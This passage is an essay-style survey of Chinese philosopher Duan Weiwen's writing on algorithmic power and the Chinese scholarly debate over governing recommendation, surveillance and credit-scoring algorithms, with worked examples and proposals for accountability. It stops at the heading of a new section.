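# Duan Weiwen on Algorithmic Power and the Governance of Algorithms

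## Duan Weiwen and the Chinese debate on algorithmic power

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology who writes on the ethics of data and artificial intelligence. One of his subjects is algorithmic power (算法权力), the capacity to shape what people see, get or do through automated data analysis and decisions. A video app company exercises a little of this power each time its software picks the next clip, and a bank exercises more when its software turns down a loan. Since about 2018, Chinese scholars, most of them in law, have argued over who holds this power and whether the traditional concepts of public authority and private right can describe it. Duan came to the question from philosophy and was writing about power and information technology ten years before this debate began.

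### Career and writings

Duan studied physics at Central China Normal University, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China. He was a fellow at the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, in 2020–2021, and wrote a report on the ethics of facial recognition as his project there. According to *Weiwen Duan*, the institute's profile of him from that time, he directed two bodies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body: the department of philosophy of science and technology in its Institute of Philosophy, and its research centre for science, technology and society. He was also a deputy chairman of a national committee of big data experts. Duan is a critic of algorithmic power, but the Berggruen Institute describes him as working closely with industry. In March 2024 Wang Shijun,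 a scholar at Nanjing Institute of Technology writing in the journal 智能社会研究 (2024), still introduced him as a research fellow of the CASS Institute of Philosophy.

His main writings on data and algorithms are these:

- 2002: *网络空间的伦理反思* (Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace), a book.
- 2008: *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* (Reflections on Information Ethics beyond the Knowledge–Power Structure), a book chapter.
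- 2018: *数据智能的算法权力及其边界校勘* (The Algorithmic Power of Data Intelligence and its Boundary Correction), a journal article.
- 2019: *人工智能与解析社会的来临* (Artificial Intelligence and the Coming of the Analytic Society), a journal article.
- 2020: *面向智能解析社会的伦理校准* (Ethical Calibration for the Intelligent Analytic Society), a journal article.
- 2020: *信息文明的伦理基础* (The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization), a book.
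- 2024: *走向负责任和可问责的金融大模型伦理治理*, an article on responsible and accountable governance of large AI models in finance.

### From records to rankings

A recommendation algorithm is a program that selects and ranks content, goods or tasks for a user, usually from records of past behaviour. For example, a platform (the company running the service) that ranks short videos stores a row of data each time someone is shown a clip, recording the person, the clip, the hour and whether the person watched to the end. Engineers feed the program millions of these rows. The program starts with more or less arbitrary numerical weights. For each row, it estimates how likely the person was to finish the clip, compares the estimate with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the estimates become useful for people and clips that were not in the training data, without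 anyone having to write a rule such as "people who watch cooking videos also watch knife-sharpening videos".

The system also builds a profile of each person, a set of traits that it infers from data and uses to predict or decide. Some traits have plain names, such as "probably a parent", while others are just columns of numbers. When the user next opens the app, the program combines the profile with the features of each candidate clip to calculate a score, say 0.62 for one and 0.18 for another, and ranks the clips by score. A lender's system can work in the same way, except that the score estimates the chance of default and the system applies a cut-off instead of ranking.

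Profiles can reveal a lot about a person from little data. Drawing on the German sociologist Christoph Kucklick, Wang reports in 智能社会研究 that Facebook's public "likes" alone were enough to infer a user's sexual orientation with 88% accuracy and, with 75% accuracy, whether the user had bought drugs. His other example is Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, whose database held 10,000 to 20,000 items on each of 166 million voters, so its analysts could address voters individually instead of reasoning about groups. In the 2019 article, which Wang cites, Duan likened data to the lenses of the thirteenth century because data reveal conduct that nobody could observe in such detail before. However, accuracy figures like Kucklick's measure success over many users and don't show whether the guess about any one user was right.

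### Opacity, bias and accountability

A system is opaque when the people it affects, and sometimes its operators, cannot tell how it reached its output. Xinmin Weekly's *一指之隔 个人信息与暗网之祸* (2023) describes a case from Liu Xinyu, whom a young law student consulted in 2022. The student posted videos of herself dancing, which usually drew a few hundred views. Then a new video drew dozens of times as many, along with obscene comments accusing her of making borderline sexual content. She suspected that the platform had tagged the video as such and pushed it to users who look for that material. Liu and his colleagues concluded that the tags and the logic behind them would be very hard to obtain as evidence, and the student had no way to find out whether she was right.

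Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage to some people that comes from a system's data, design or use. Suppose a firm that has hired few women uses its past hiring records to train a program to sort job applications. The program will tend to score women lower even if nobody intended it. Removing the field for sex may not help, since schools, hobbies and career breaks give much of the same information. In *在伦理之前*, Xu treats bias, dependence on data and the "black box" as inherent technical defects of machine learning, and thinks it unfair to criticise them first as ethical failures. That seems right about where the skewed scores come from, but it doesn't cover the firm's decision to use them to sort applicants.

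Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision, have it reviewed and bear the consequences. Chinese consumers call it 杀熟 ("fleecing the regulars") when software charges loyal customers more. Liu told Xinmin Weekly that a customer who has overpaid for a plane ticket must first be sure the law is on her side, then find the time to sue, and then face a company that holds the evidence. If the company expects to lose, it may offer five or even ten free tickets to avoid a judgment, and most people accept. The settlement leaves the customer better off, but the company has explained nothing, no court has ruled on the pricing, and the next customer faces the same obstacles.

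### Two meanings of 算法治理

The Chinese term 算法治理 joins "algorithm" to "governance" without marking which one acts on the other. It can mean governance by algorithms, in which states or firms use algorithms to manage people. Zhang and Li use it in this sense in *算法治理逻辑预设中的悖论与范式变革*, to describe a new form of government based on AI. One of the paradoxes they find in it is the self-fulfilling prediction. If software sends more police to a district, the police will record more crime there, and the figures will seem to confirm the software's prediction.

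The same four characters can also mean governance of algorithms, that is, the rules, institutions and practices that constrain algorithms and those who run them. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are an example.

Governance by algorithms and governance of algorithms are easy to confuse because one official programme can involve both. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, describes regulators whose devices collect data automatically, whose networks pool it, and whose software then issues the decision, which is governance by algorithms. He also calls for limits on what such software may decide alone, a right for citizens to refuse automated decisions, and audits and human checks on the software's accuracy, which are governance of algorithms. A government can be keen to use algorithms and still neglect to regulate them.

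### How the term entered Chinese scholarship

Chinese writers on digital technology discussed power before they discussed algorithms. In *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, Sun and Xiao (2024) trace the discussion of power from a 1999 article on digital television through "technological power" in 2007 to "digital power" in media studies in 2010. In his 2008 chapter, which belongs to this period, Duan describes the internet and mobile networks as an "information space" under a "knowledge–power" structure, but does not discuss algorithms. He takes the idea of knowledge–power from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that modern knowledge about people also served to discipline them.

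Legal scholars took up algorithmic power in 2018. Sun and Xiao, who work on digital law at Zhejiang University, count more than fifty articles on it since then in CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals. Most deal with black boxes, discrimination, privacy or fair procedure. Only a few, they write, approach algorithms through "philosophical subjectivity and rights protection". Subjectivity here means a person's standing as someone who forms her own aims and judgments. As an example, they cite a 2018 article by "Duan, W.", whose title matches Duan Weiwen's article on data intelligence. Duan was therefore part of the debate from its first year, but few others took his approach.

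Lawyers soon disagreed among themselves about remedies. Chen Jinghui argued in 2020 that if algorithmic power matters, algorithms raise a question of due process, and that the law does better to impose fair procedure than to try to open the black box. This is attractive because judges know how to assess a procedure and mostly cannot read code. Sun and Xiao consider the approach feasible but too narrow. In their example of automated surveillance against crime, engineers can answer for the accuracy of the software but cannot decide which street corner it should watch, and even a flawless procedure can leave open whether to use the system there at all.

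Scholars did not agree on the definition of algorithmic power either. Hao (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, cites this dispute as one reason proposals to regulate algorithmic power had not become a coherent programme, and notes that some authors hold that an algorithm simply is power. Ouyang, whom Sun and Xiao cite, replied in the same year that algorithms are tools, and that power appears only when people use them for some purpose. Ouyang's view is more convincing, because a sorting program that nobody depends on has no power over anyone until, for example, an employer uses it to choose whom to interview.

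The term has since spread beyond law. In management research, *算法权力在管理领域的研究回顾、探索与展望* (Bao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an algorithm's control and influence over its targets' behaviour by supervising their work, standardising their conduct and steering how they think. *Theoretical Responses to Algorithmic Power's Intervention in Global Governance* (Cai, 2026) applies it to relations among the actors in world politics. Sun and Xiao had expected "digital power" to replace it, reasoning that algorithms are only one part of digital technology, but both terms are still in use.

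### Platforms, the state, or neither

Many Chinese authors begin with the large platforms and call what they hold digital private power (数字私权力). The argument for calling it power is that it reaches so much of ordinary life without any authority granted by the state. Zhou and Huang (2026), in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性*, write that China takes its census every ten years and the government's social credit system relies on formal records such as court judgments and administrative penalties, while a commercial platform can follow more than a hundred million users and update their credit scores continuously. Those scores affect renting, shopping and travel. In food delivery, another of their examples, the platform organises the rider's working day by setting the delivery time to the minute, planning the route and adjusting the area served.

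A Marxist version of this view focuses on the platform's owners rather than the platform itself. *解蔽数智时代的算法权力及其抽象统治*, an article from 2025, argues that algorithmic power is itself subject to the power of capital, and that people submit to it because they mistake a merely formal freedom for real freedom. On this view, better procedures inside the company would do little, and the article's proposed remedies include limits on capital's control of algorithms.

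Other scholars worry more about the state, whose digital public power (数字公权力) is backed by legal force. Wang Shijun argues in 智能社会研究 that citizens would struggle to resist a "digital Leviathan" because the state has better technology, more money and the lawful use of force. Wang adds that fine-grained data lets the state treat each person differently, which makes it harder for people to find common cause. Sun and Xiao report one line of administrative law scholarship that holds the agency responsible when such a system goes wrong, because the agency sets the rules and a contractor merely codes them.

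Wang Xixin (2025) argues in *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* that when government builds its digital infrastructure with private firms, some public decision-making passes to those firms, beyond the reach of the usual accountability mechanisms. Pooling data across departments also blurs their separate remits. An agency may still be legally responsible, but if its officials no longer know which choices the contractor made, they will have trouble explaining them.

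Zhou and Huang think it is a mistake to classify digital power as either public or private. They borrow the idea of a "third realm" from the historian Philip Huang (黄宗智), who used it for the space between the informal community and the formal court, where people in Qing-dynasty China settled most of their dealings with the state. They say digital power belongs to a new third realm and is an "intermediate power" in its own right. Part of their argument is that private law, which lets people do whatever it does not forbid, and public law, which lets officials do only what it authorises, both presuppose an identifiable holder of power. In digital systems, however, the rules are in code and settings, and control often takes effect without anyone giving an order.

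Zhou and Huang's best illustration is a housing compound where a face-recognition gate shuts out owners who are behind on their management fees. The owner is punished although nobody has issued a command or served a document. They conclude that the technical system itself exercises power here, rather than the government or the management company. This describes what the owner meets at the gate very well, but it is much less convincing as an account of who is responsible, because somebody decided to connect the gate to the fee records and somebody could disconnect it. Saying that the system itself holds the power gives the management company an excuse it does not deserve. Zhou and Huang partly guard against this. They call "intermediate power" a descriptive concept with no direct effect yet on rights and duties, and they would still test digital power for legality, proportionality, due process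 and accountability.

Duan's 2008 chapter predates all of these positions and does not fit neatly into any of them. Duan lists the parties who build information space, including users, service providers, hardware and software makers, regulators and the state, and says that those with the advantage in knowledge and power dominate. In his account, both platforms and governments can be dominant. It also makes clear who holds power, which the third-realm account has trouble doing. He was more concerned, though, with the people subject to that power, whose attention and desires the information industry had already learned to exploit.

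## How algorithms gain power over people

Duan traces the power of algorithms to a change in how societies learn about their members. In *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society* (2022), an English article with almost the same title as his 2020 Chinese one, he writes that data increasingly record what people do and also influence it. Firms and agencies record behaviour, analyse it, and use the analysis to change the behaviour they will record next.

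### The analytic society

Duan calls a society that works this way 解析社会, the analytic society ("analysis society" in the 2022 article). The verb 解析 means to take something apart to understand it. Duan defines the analytic society as one whose operation and governance both depend on analysing human behaviour with data and intelligent algorithms. A society can have a lot of data without meeting this definition. A census, for example, gives a government plenty of data, but nobody uses it to decide what a particular person will see or pay tomorrow.

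Duan thinks this society arrived quietly, before anyone had properly examined the belief behind it, which he calls dataism. Dataism is roughly the view that data can capture whatever matters about the world. He objects that its "value rationality" remains unexamined. The phrase comes from the sociologist Max Weber and concerns whether an aim is worth pursuing, not how efficiently someone pursues it.

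Duan's main criticism is about what surveillance systems can know. He describes intelligent surveillance as "speculative cognition", by which he seems to mean that the system can't observe a person's reasons and has to guess them from traces. He takes this from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from how things appear in experience. For example, a woman knows why she walks past the same shop every evening, but the system has to guess from a series of locations. According to Duan, such guesswork may be wrong about people and also interfere improperly with their agency, their capacity to act on their own judgment.

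Misreading people and interfering with their behaviour are separate problems, and better software only helps with the first. A betting app that correctly infers that a user loses self-control after midnight, and sends its offers then, interferes without misreading. Duan's other worry applies to such cases. He says that data-driven "social computing" calculates human behaviour in an attempt to influence it, and that this puts the value of human behaviour itself in question. He probably means that once a company treats behaviour as a quantity to raise or lower, somebody needs to ask what that behaviour was worth to the person.

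### From one record to the next

Duan outlines the process, and an example from Xu (2026), in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, makes it easier to see who gains power at each step. Xu, a doctoral student in philosophy at Wuhan University, describes a car insurer that estimates a driver's risk from facts such as years of experience, sex and past accidents, and bases the premium on that estimate. Suppose the insurer also gives its customers a phone app that records how they drive.

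The insurer gains some power over its customers by choosing what the app records. The app logs speed, time of day and every hard stop, but not the child who ran into the road. The driver knows the app is running, but she usually doesn't know which readings it keeps or who else receives them. She can't add the child because the record has no field for it. The misreading that Duan describes can start with this incomplete record, before anyone has trained a model.

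Analysts then turn the records into a profile, and their choices determine which of the driver's traits count. Xu explains that software at this stage removes abnormal readings, discards what looks irrelevant to the task and fills gaps with estimates. A profile can therefore contain "facts" about the driver that nobody observed. The analysts may also use clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups without preset labels. She can't dispute her place in such a group the way she could dispute being called reckless, because she doesn't know the group exists.

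The next step, prediction, gives power to whoever chooses what to predict. From the same profile, the insurer could estimate her chance of an accident, the likely cost of her claims, or how far it can raise the price before she leaves. She may never learn which of these it chose. Even if she saw her score, she would have trouble refuting it, because a year without an accident would not disprove a 12% chance of having one. Xu adds that many learning methods assume future cases will resemble the training data, so a self-driving model trained only on motorways does badly in a city. She could not tell from the score alone whether the insurer had used its model outside the conditions where it works.

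Managers decide what follows from the score. If they raise her premium, she gets a bill and can complain, ask for reasons or change insurer. A nudge is much harder to object to, because she loses nothing she could name in a complaint. For example, the app might send its renewal offer at the hour when she tends to accept things quickly, or show a discount only after she has looked at a competitor. In both cases the insurer uses its knowledge of her conduct to alter it, which is very close to what Duan means by influencing behaviour through calculating it.

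The insurer then records her response. She may brake more gently, which is good. She may also stop driving at night because the app marks late trips as risky, and the insurer's data will then suggest that she prefers to drive by day. If the premium rises so much that she cancels the policy, the insurer never finds out whether she would have had an accident. Such mistakes don't show up in its data, so it can keep making them. The policing case in Zhang and Li's *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance* is slightly different, because the extra patrols there produce evidence that seems to confirm the prediction, whereas here the evidence against it is never produced. In both cases, the party that keeps the records has the advantage. The insurer can compare thousands of responses and adjust its offers, while each driver knows only her own case.

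### How far the loop can go

A small calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. It is an illustration and not one of Duan's examples. Take a feed that allots space to topics according to past clicks, and a user who clicks on 30% of the sports items she sees and 20% of the others. The feed starts with 50 sports items and 50 others. She clicks on 15 of the former and 10 of the latter, so sports received 15 of her 25 clicks and gets 60% of the next round. If sports has a share *s* of the feed in one round, its share in the next is:

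0.3*s* / (0.3*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*))

The ratio of sports to everything else grows by half each round. Sports fills 69% of the feed after two rounds, 77% after three and about 98% after ten. The user still likes sports only moderately more than the rest, but the program counts her clicks without allowing for how often it showed her sports.

Real systems differ from this simple case in ways that weaken the effect. Engineers can divide clicks by the number of times an item appeared, which removes the error completely in the simple case. They can also reserve part of the feed for material that the user's history does not favour, partly to find out whether her tastes have changed. The table compares the original rule with both corrections, assuming for the second that a fifth of the feed is always split evenly between sports and other topics.

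| Round | Sports share, raw clicks | Sports share, clicks per showing | Sports share, a fifth of the feed split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 60% | 68% |
| Long run | almost 100% | 60% | 76% |

Boredom can also stop the feed from narrowing. If the user's click rate on sports falls to 20% by the time sports fills 70% of the feed, the share of sports stops growing there. She can also search for something else, follow friends with other interests or, in China, use her legal right to switch off personalised recommendation. So the loop need not end in a single-topic feed, and how far it goes depends heavily on choices by the platform's engineers that the user never sees.

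### Evidence on information cocoons

In Chinese discussions, this worry is usually called the information cocoon (信息茧房), a narrowing of what a person sees that writers attribute to both personal choice and personalised recommendation. The two causes are hard to separate by observing ordinary users, since someone whose feed is full of sports may have chosen to see sports.

Liu Heqing and Liang Yucheng dealt with this by using dummy accounts. In *透视算法黑箱* (2023), whose abstract appears in Social Sciences Perspectives, they had several of these accounts interact with a digital platform over a long period, then inferred how its algorithm behaved from what the platform sent them. They measured variety by topic and by meaning. To compare meanings, they used a semantic vector space, in which a program represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

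The two measures gave opposite results. The algorithm increased the accounts' chances of receiving information on varied topics, but it narrowed the range of meaning in what they received, and each account settled into a fairly fixed region of the space. For example, a feed could cover football, cooking and house prices while every item in it is an angry story about someone getting cheated. A regulator who counted only topics would judge that feed to be diverse.

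This is evidence against the sports example taken literally, because that example is about topics, and topics became more varied. It supports the broader idea that a platform can confine a user without her noticing, since people notice a missing topic more easily than a missing point of view. But the experiment used dummy accounts, and real people get bored, talk to colleagues and read newspapers, so it tells us much more about what the platform sends to an account than about what a person ends up knowing or believing.

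Zhang Yuze, a lecturer in communication at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks people blame algorithms for far too much. In *Algorithms are Never the Culprit for Tearing Society Apart*, he argues that the empirical evidence that algorithms cause social division is weak. He blames deep inequality and psychological bias instead, and doubts that adjusting code will do much to repair politics. Zhang and the dummy-account study can both be right. A narrow feed can divide a society only if people see little else and what they see changes their views, and the study provides no evidence on either point.

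Much of this scepticism doesn't undermine Duan's diagnosis, because he writes only that social computing *attempts* to influence behaviour, which it may fail to do. Much of algorithmic power also doesn't depend on persuading anyone. A bank's software can turn down a loan regardless of what the applicant reads. The evidence on cocoons applies to nudges, where it supports a more modest claim than that algorithms decide what people think.

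### Defects or wrongs

Bias can enter the insurance example at several points. The app may run only on newer phones, so the insurer knows less about poorer drivers. The insurer may also treat night driving as a sign of recklessness, even though many people driving at 3 a.m. are nurses. The process tends to become more opaque from data collection to scoring. The insurer could quickly publish a list of what the app records, but its own engineers may be unable to explain why a complicated model gave one driver a high score.

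Duan seems to treat these faults mainly as ethical problems rooted in the technology. His summary lists misreading, improper interference and technological abuse. Misreading is a limit on what the method can know, while the other two are wrongs that somebody commits. He also points to the political side by choosing algorithmic power as his subject and remarking that the governance of the analytic society rests on this analysis. Zhang and Li are more explicitly political. They count "depoliticisation" among the paradoxes of governing by algorithm and want to bring the algorithms back under political control. The concern is that a question citizens ought to argue about, such as how much surveillance a district should accept, becomes a question about the accuracy of a model.

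Xu, who does not cite Duan, puts the technical defects first. He traces bias to the data, the designers and the algorithm itself, and thinks the last source can never be eliminated. A program cannot rank things without a criterion that favours some over others, or learn from data without making assumptions. In Xu's view, most bias of this kind is reliable and morally neutral, and discrimination happens when people act on biased output without checking it. He concludes that redesigning the technology on ethical grounds is almost pointless, and that ethics should focus on limiting the consequences.

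Xu is right that a program with no preferences could not rank anything, so it makes no sense to demand such a program. But a company isn't necessarily stuck with the particular preference its program has. The feed above needs some rule for allotting space, though changing one line of that rule holds sports at 60% instead of letting it take over. If the engineers know this and keep the old rule because it brings in more clicks, "innate defect" is a poor description of the result.

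The same problem affects Xu's account of opacity. Some of the causes he lists are technical, such as models with huge numbers of parameters and training that adjusts them automatically. But he also lists companies hiding details to protect trade secrets or prevent attacks, and they could choose to hide less. He notes that some researchers have stopped trying to explain black boxes and instead build models that people can interpret from the outset, so using an opaque model is a choice when an interpretable one works about as well.

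Xu and Duan start from different positions but are closer on the remaining point, since both attribute much of the wrong to how people use a system's output. Xu's argument is least useful for accurate systems. The betting app that can detect when its user is weakest has no defect that an engineer would recognise, and Duan's objection to it still holds.

### Whose power it is

Marxist writers instead question whether the power belongs to algorithms at all. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, argues that the benefits and risks of AI come from how people apply it, which depends in turn on the mode of production, roughly who owns the means of producing things and who works for whom. Li Jiangjing (2023), in *数字帝国主义算法控制下的意识形态风险及防范*, calls algorithmic control a new form of the rule of capital. She says it consists of control over users' data, the content available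 to them and the time they spend paying attention, and that the motives behind it are to extract surplus value and extend political power.

An essay on digital labour in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀* (2026) questions whether the algorithmic workplace is new. It classes such workplaces as a subtype of a despotic way of organising production that goes back to the 1980s, and adds that management without algorithms is still central to them. The essay relies on the sociologist Michael Burawoy's idea of "hegemonic despotism", in which employers combine workers' consent with coercion and fear. This is persuasive for food delivery, where a rider given 28 minutes by the software may fear being late because he needs the income and the platform can cut it.

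*Unveiling Algorithmic Power and Its Abstract Domination in the Digital Intelligence Era* argues that algorithmic power is subject to capital, and attributes much of people's calm acceptance of this power to illusion. It also recognises that people respond differently. Some identify with the system without realising it, some see through it but compromise for sensible reasons, and some resist. This is a useful correction to accounts in which users are simply fooled, since the driver who keeps the insurer's app to save money may understand the bargain very well.

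One way to compare the Marxist explanation with Duan's is to imagine the same software under a different owner. A city government that ran a news app without advertising and allotted space by raw clicks would get 60%, 69% and 77% sports, just as a company would. Police forces and welfare offices can also misread people from data without profiting from it. Ownership explains much of why a company would choose to count clicks, and why it might be slow to correct the rule when doing so would reduce its revenue. Duan's diagnosis explains less about those motives, but it also covers agencies without shareholders.

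## Duan's proposals for limiting algorithmic power

Duan objects to steering people as well as misreading them, so better engineering can't be his whole remedy. The words he uses for the remedy in his titles suggest that he wants to correct algorithmic power rather than abolish it.

### Correction and calibration

In 2018 Duan wrote of correcting the boundaries of algorithmic power, using the word 校勘, which means comparing copies of an old text to find errors. In 2020 he used 校准, which means calibrating an instrument. Both require something external to check against, such as an older manuscript or a standard weight. Duan's criticism of surveillance suggests a possible standard for algorithms. If a system can only guess at people's reasons, someone has to check its guesses against the reasons people actually have.

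This supports limiting what a machine may decide from an inference alone. Suppose a bank's software infers from late-night payments that a customer gambles. That guess could justify asking her about it, but not refusing her a loan before she has had a chance to answer. As with the betting app, Duan's concern for agency also gives the customer a reason to refuse steering even when the guess behind it is correct.

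Correcting false entries in the record would not be enough either. Wang Shijun, in 智能社会研究, draws on Duan's 2019 article for the idea that data act as a mirror that both reveals social reality and helps construct it. Lending, like police patrols, can produce a self-fulfilling prediction. A poor score brings a higher rate, which makes default more likely, and the default then enters the borrower's record. Every entry is true, but the bank helped cause the default. Wang also quotes Duan's 2020 article, in which Duan lists face recognition, smart wristbands, dashcams and street cameras and calls the result a "strange fruit", a world that watches people tirelessly. A rule that applies only when a bank makes its decision would not limit this surveillance.

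### One refused loan

Duan's 2024 article is about large models in finance. These AI systems are trained on huge amounts of data and can write text and handle many kinds of task. In the title, he calls for governance that is responsible (负责任) and accountable (可问责). Being responsible means taking proper care, which a bank can do with nobody watching, but being accountable requires another party who is entitled to ask questions and impose consequences. A bank could test its model very carefully and still leave a refused applicant with nobody to ask about the decision.

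In *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究*, Zhang Runchi, Yue Zhonggang and colleagues (2026) cite an industry estimate that China had 960 million digital finance users at the end of 2024. They list credit risk assessment among the main uses of AI models in digital finance and warn about the risks of black-box models.

The following hypothetical example is not Duan's, but it shows what the two words would require in practice. A woman applies to borrow 50,000 yuan for a year. The bank's model estimates a 13% chance that she will default. The bank's cut-off is 10%, so the software rejects her application within seconds.

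The bank should have to explain the refusal, because it chose the model and the cut-off and is the only party she has dealt with. Some regulators already take this position. *Big Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, holds an institution's governing body and senior managers accountable for what their AI applications decide, including applications that decide on the institution's behalf. Under the guidance, models should also be more explainable when more depends on them.

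A useful explanation would include which facts counted most against her and what would have changed the result. Large models create a new difficulty because they can write a fluent letter giving reasons that had nothing to do with the score. If the letter cites her short time in her current job, the bank can check that reason by having an analyst rerun the application with a longer time in the job. If the score stays at 13%, the reason is false.

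The loan officer who reviews a refusal needs the authority to overturn it and to consider evidence the model didn't have, such as a new employment contract. An officer who sees only "13%" will probably confirm the refusal. But even a good officer can't tell from one application whether the model overstates risk for people like the applicant. To find out, the bank could lend to 200 similar applicants whom the model scores at about 13%. If the model is right, about 26 of them will default. If only 12 do, the bank has been turning away people who were well below its own cut-off. The bank has some reason to run this test, since refusing good customers loses it business, but much less reason when the group is small.

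Compensation is harder to arrange than explanation or review. Suppose the woman borrows elsewhere at 18% instead of 8%, which costs her an extra 5,000 yuan over the year, and then repays on time. Her repayment doesn't prove that the bank made an error. Of every 100 people accurately scored as having a 13% risk of default, 87 would repay, so a bank with a perfect model would still refuse many reliable borrowers. It makes more sense for the bank to compensate her if it used wrong data, ignored evidence she supplied or never tested the model on people like her. Few people would sue over 5,000 yuan, so she would also need a cheap complaints body that can order the payment.

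### When the bank bought the model

The chain of accountability is most likely to break if the bank bought the model from another firm, especially if that firm built it on a third company's large model. The bank knows the cut-off but not the training data. The seller can say that it supplied only a score, and the bank can reply that the score was wrong. The applicant has no contract with anyone except the bank.

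| Party | What it can explain | What it can put right |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | The entries in her file | A wrong entry, or this one refusal |
| Bank's managers | Why they chose this model and cut-off | The cut-off, the use of the model, her losses |
| Seller of the scoring model | What the score predicts and how the firm tested it | Faults in the model, and the bank's losses from them |
| Developer of the large model | Its general tests and known weaknesses | Faults that affect every firm using it |

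*Ethical use of big data in financial services*, guidance from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, says that neither complexity nor a supplier's proprietary technology excuses senior managers from understanding the algorithms they use. The guidance doesn't give a bank the information it needs about a model it buys, so the bank has to secure that in the contract, through a right to test the model on its own applicants, notice of every update and a promise that the seller will pay for defects. The bank also needs a stored copy of each version, because if the seller updates the model every month, the version that refused an applicant in March may no longer exist when she complains in May.

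A small bank may not be able to get such terms from a large supplier. Cheng Xuejun (2024), in *生成式AI下超大金融服务平台滥用算法权力的风险规制*, warns that very large financial platforms using generative AI can abuse their algorithmic power, with dangers of monopoly, control and systemic financial risk. A shared model would bring some of these dangers to ordinary lending. If forty banks rent the same model, all forty will repeat its mistake about the woman, and she can't escape it by going to a competitor. A regulator would then do better to examine the supplier once than to ask forty banks about a system that none of them built.

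### What people can do with an explanation

Most people can't read a model, and publishing its code wouldn't help a refused applicant. In *Publicity of Algorithms and Its Realization in Algorithmic Governance*, Zhang Haizhu (2023) argues that disclosure doesn't depend on code. For government systems, he wants agencies to disclose when they use an algorithm, who designed, owns and controls it, and what aims, values and data went into it. The public doesn't need to master the technology to understand this information, and he thinks officials who say a black box makes disclosure impossible are largely making an excuse.

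The same information would help the loan applicant. If she knew that software had refused her and which firm supplied it, she could complain to the right people or find others with the same experience. Disclosure would also help her indirectly, by letting people with more time and skill examine the software. Zhang Haizhu gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica found serious racial bias in it, without the defendants having to understand the statistics themselves.

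Another objection is that people who understand a system will game it. Zhang and Li describe a paradox in which full transparency makes an algorithm fail, because people adjust their behaviour to its rules. This is a problem only for some facts. An applicant who learns that the bank checks her balance on the day she applies can borrow money from her brother for the afternoon, which improves her score without making her any safer to lend to. If she learns that unpaid bills count against her and pays them, her score improves and she also becomes a safer borrower. The risk of gaming therefore justifies withholding some details, but it doesn't justify refusing an applicant without giving reasons.

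Duan's criticism also shows why explanation alone is not enough. An applicant may understand exactly how the bank guessed at her reliability and still object to a decision based on a guess. She needs a way to refuse automated assessment and ask a person to decide. That option has to be practical. If an automated decision takes ten seconds and a human one takes three weeks, most people who need money will accept the automated one.

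### Ethics review in a firm that profits

Lawyers have also proposed ethics review to catch problems before they affect customers. *应对“科林格里奇困境”* (Guo and Shang, 2023) starts from the British scholar David Collingridge's dilemma that nobody can foresee early on what a technology will do, and by the time its effects are clear, people depend on it too much to change it easily. Guo and Shang want financial firms to set up ethics bodies and rules before launch, to reassess and disclose while the system runs, and to let ethics and law inform each other afterwards. Their scheme combines a rigid minimum with flexible boundaries above it.

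The flexible part works only as well as the committee that applies it. Suppose a bank's new scoring model brings in an extra 30 million yuan a year, and the ethics committee finds it unfair to night-shift nurses because it treats late payments as a sign of disorder. If the committee can only advise, and its members work for the bank, the bank will probably keep the model. Duan asks for governance that is accountable as well as responsible, which requires more than the firm's good intentions. A committee that answers only to the bank's managers does not provide that accountability.

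Lin's (2026) proposals in *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector* could give the rules more force. She favours guidelines that later become binding law, with requirements proportionate to the risk of each use and built into banks' existing risk controls. This is practical, since a bank's risk department usually has far more authority than an ethics committee. But banks developed those controls mainly to prevent their own losses, and a bank loses almost nothing when it unfairly refuses an applicant. Regulators would have to make banks treat harm to applicants as a risk in its own right.

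### Generative AI and the Fudan report

Duan's subject widened from surveillance to large models between 2020 and 2024, and his latest connection with the field is as an adviser to a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026. It lists Duan as one of nine expert advisers, separately from the writing team of twelve, and gives his posts as research fellow at two CASS centres, one for promoting cultural development and one for promoting AI research. Being an adviser doesn't make him an author of the report's proposals or show that he agrees with them.

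Yang and colleagues accept that ethical principles are less binding than law, and say that AI ethics has been turning to institutions, legislation and engineering to make up for this. They propose an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. One part of the system measures "ethical friction", or how far the system's predictions depart from those of a reference model. When total friction passes a threshold set by humans, the system stops acting automatically. A second part isolates the conflicting instructions and tries to reconcile them. If it can't, the case goes to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, whose ruling is final. Yang and colleagues aim to catch more than 90% of potential conflicts and to describe more than 95% of them clearly enough for the committee to decide.

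The plan covers finance, but it might not help the refused borrower. If the reference model learned from the same lending history as the bank's model, both will give the night-shift nurse a low score and the system will register no friction. Nor can anyone calculate the 90% target without an independent count of the conflicts the system missed. The committee could also be overloaded. If a lender handles a million applications a month and the system suspends 1% of them, the committee receives 10,000 cases a month. Still, a committee with outside members and the power to make the final decision comes closer to accountability than a bank reviewing itself.

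The plan also departs from Duan's earlier concerns. Yang and colleagues want to settle relations between humans and a new kind of machine, but in Duan's 2008 account the powerful parties were firms, regulators and states. A contract with the machine would change little about the relations among them.

### The state's own algorithms

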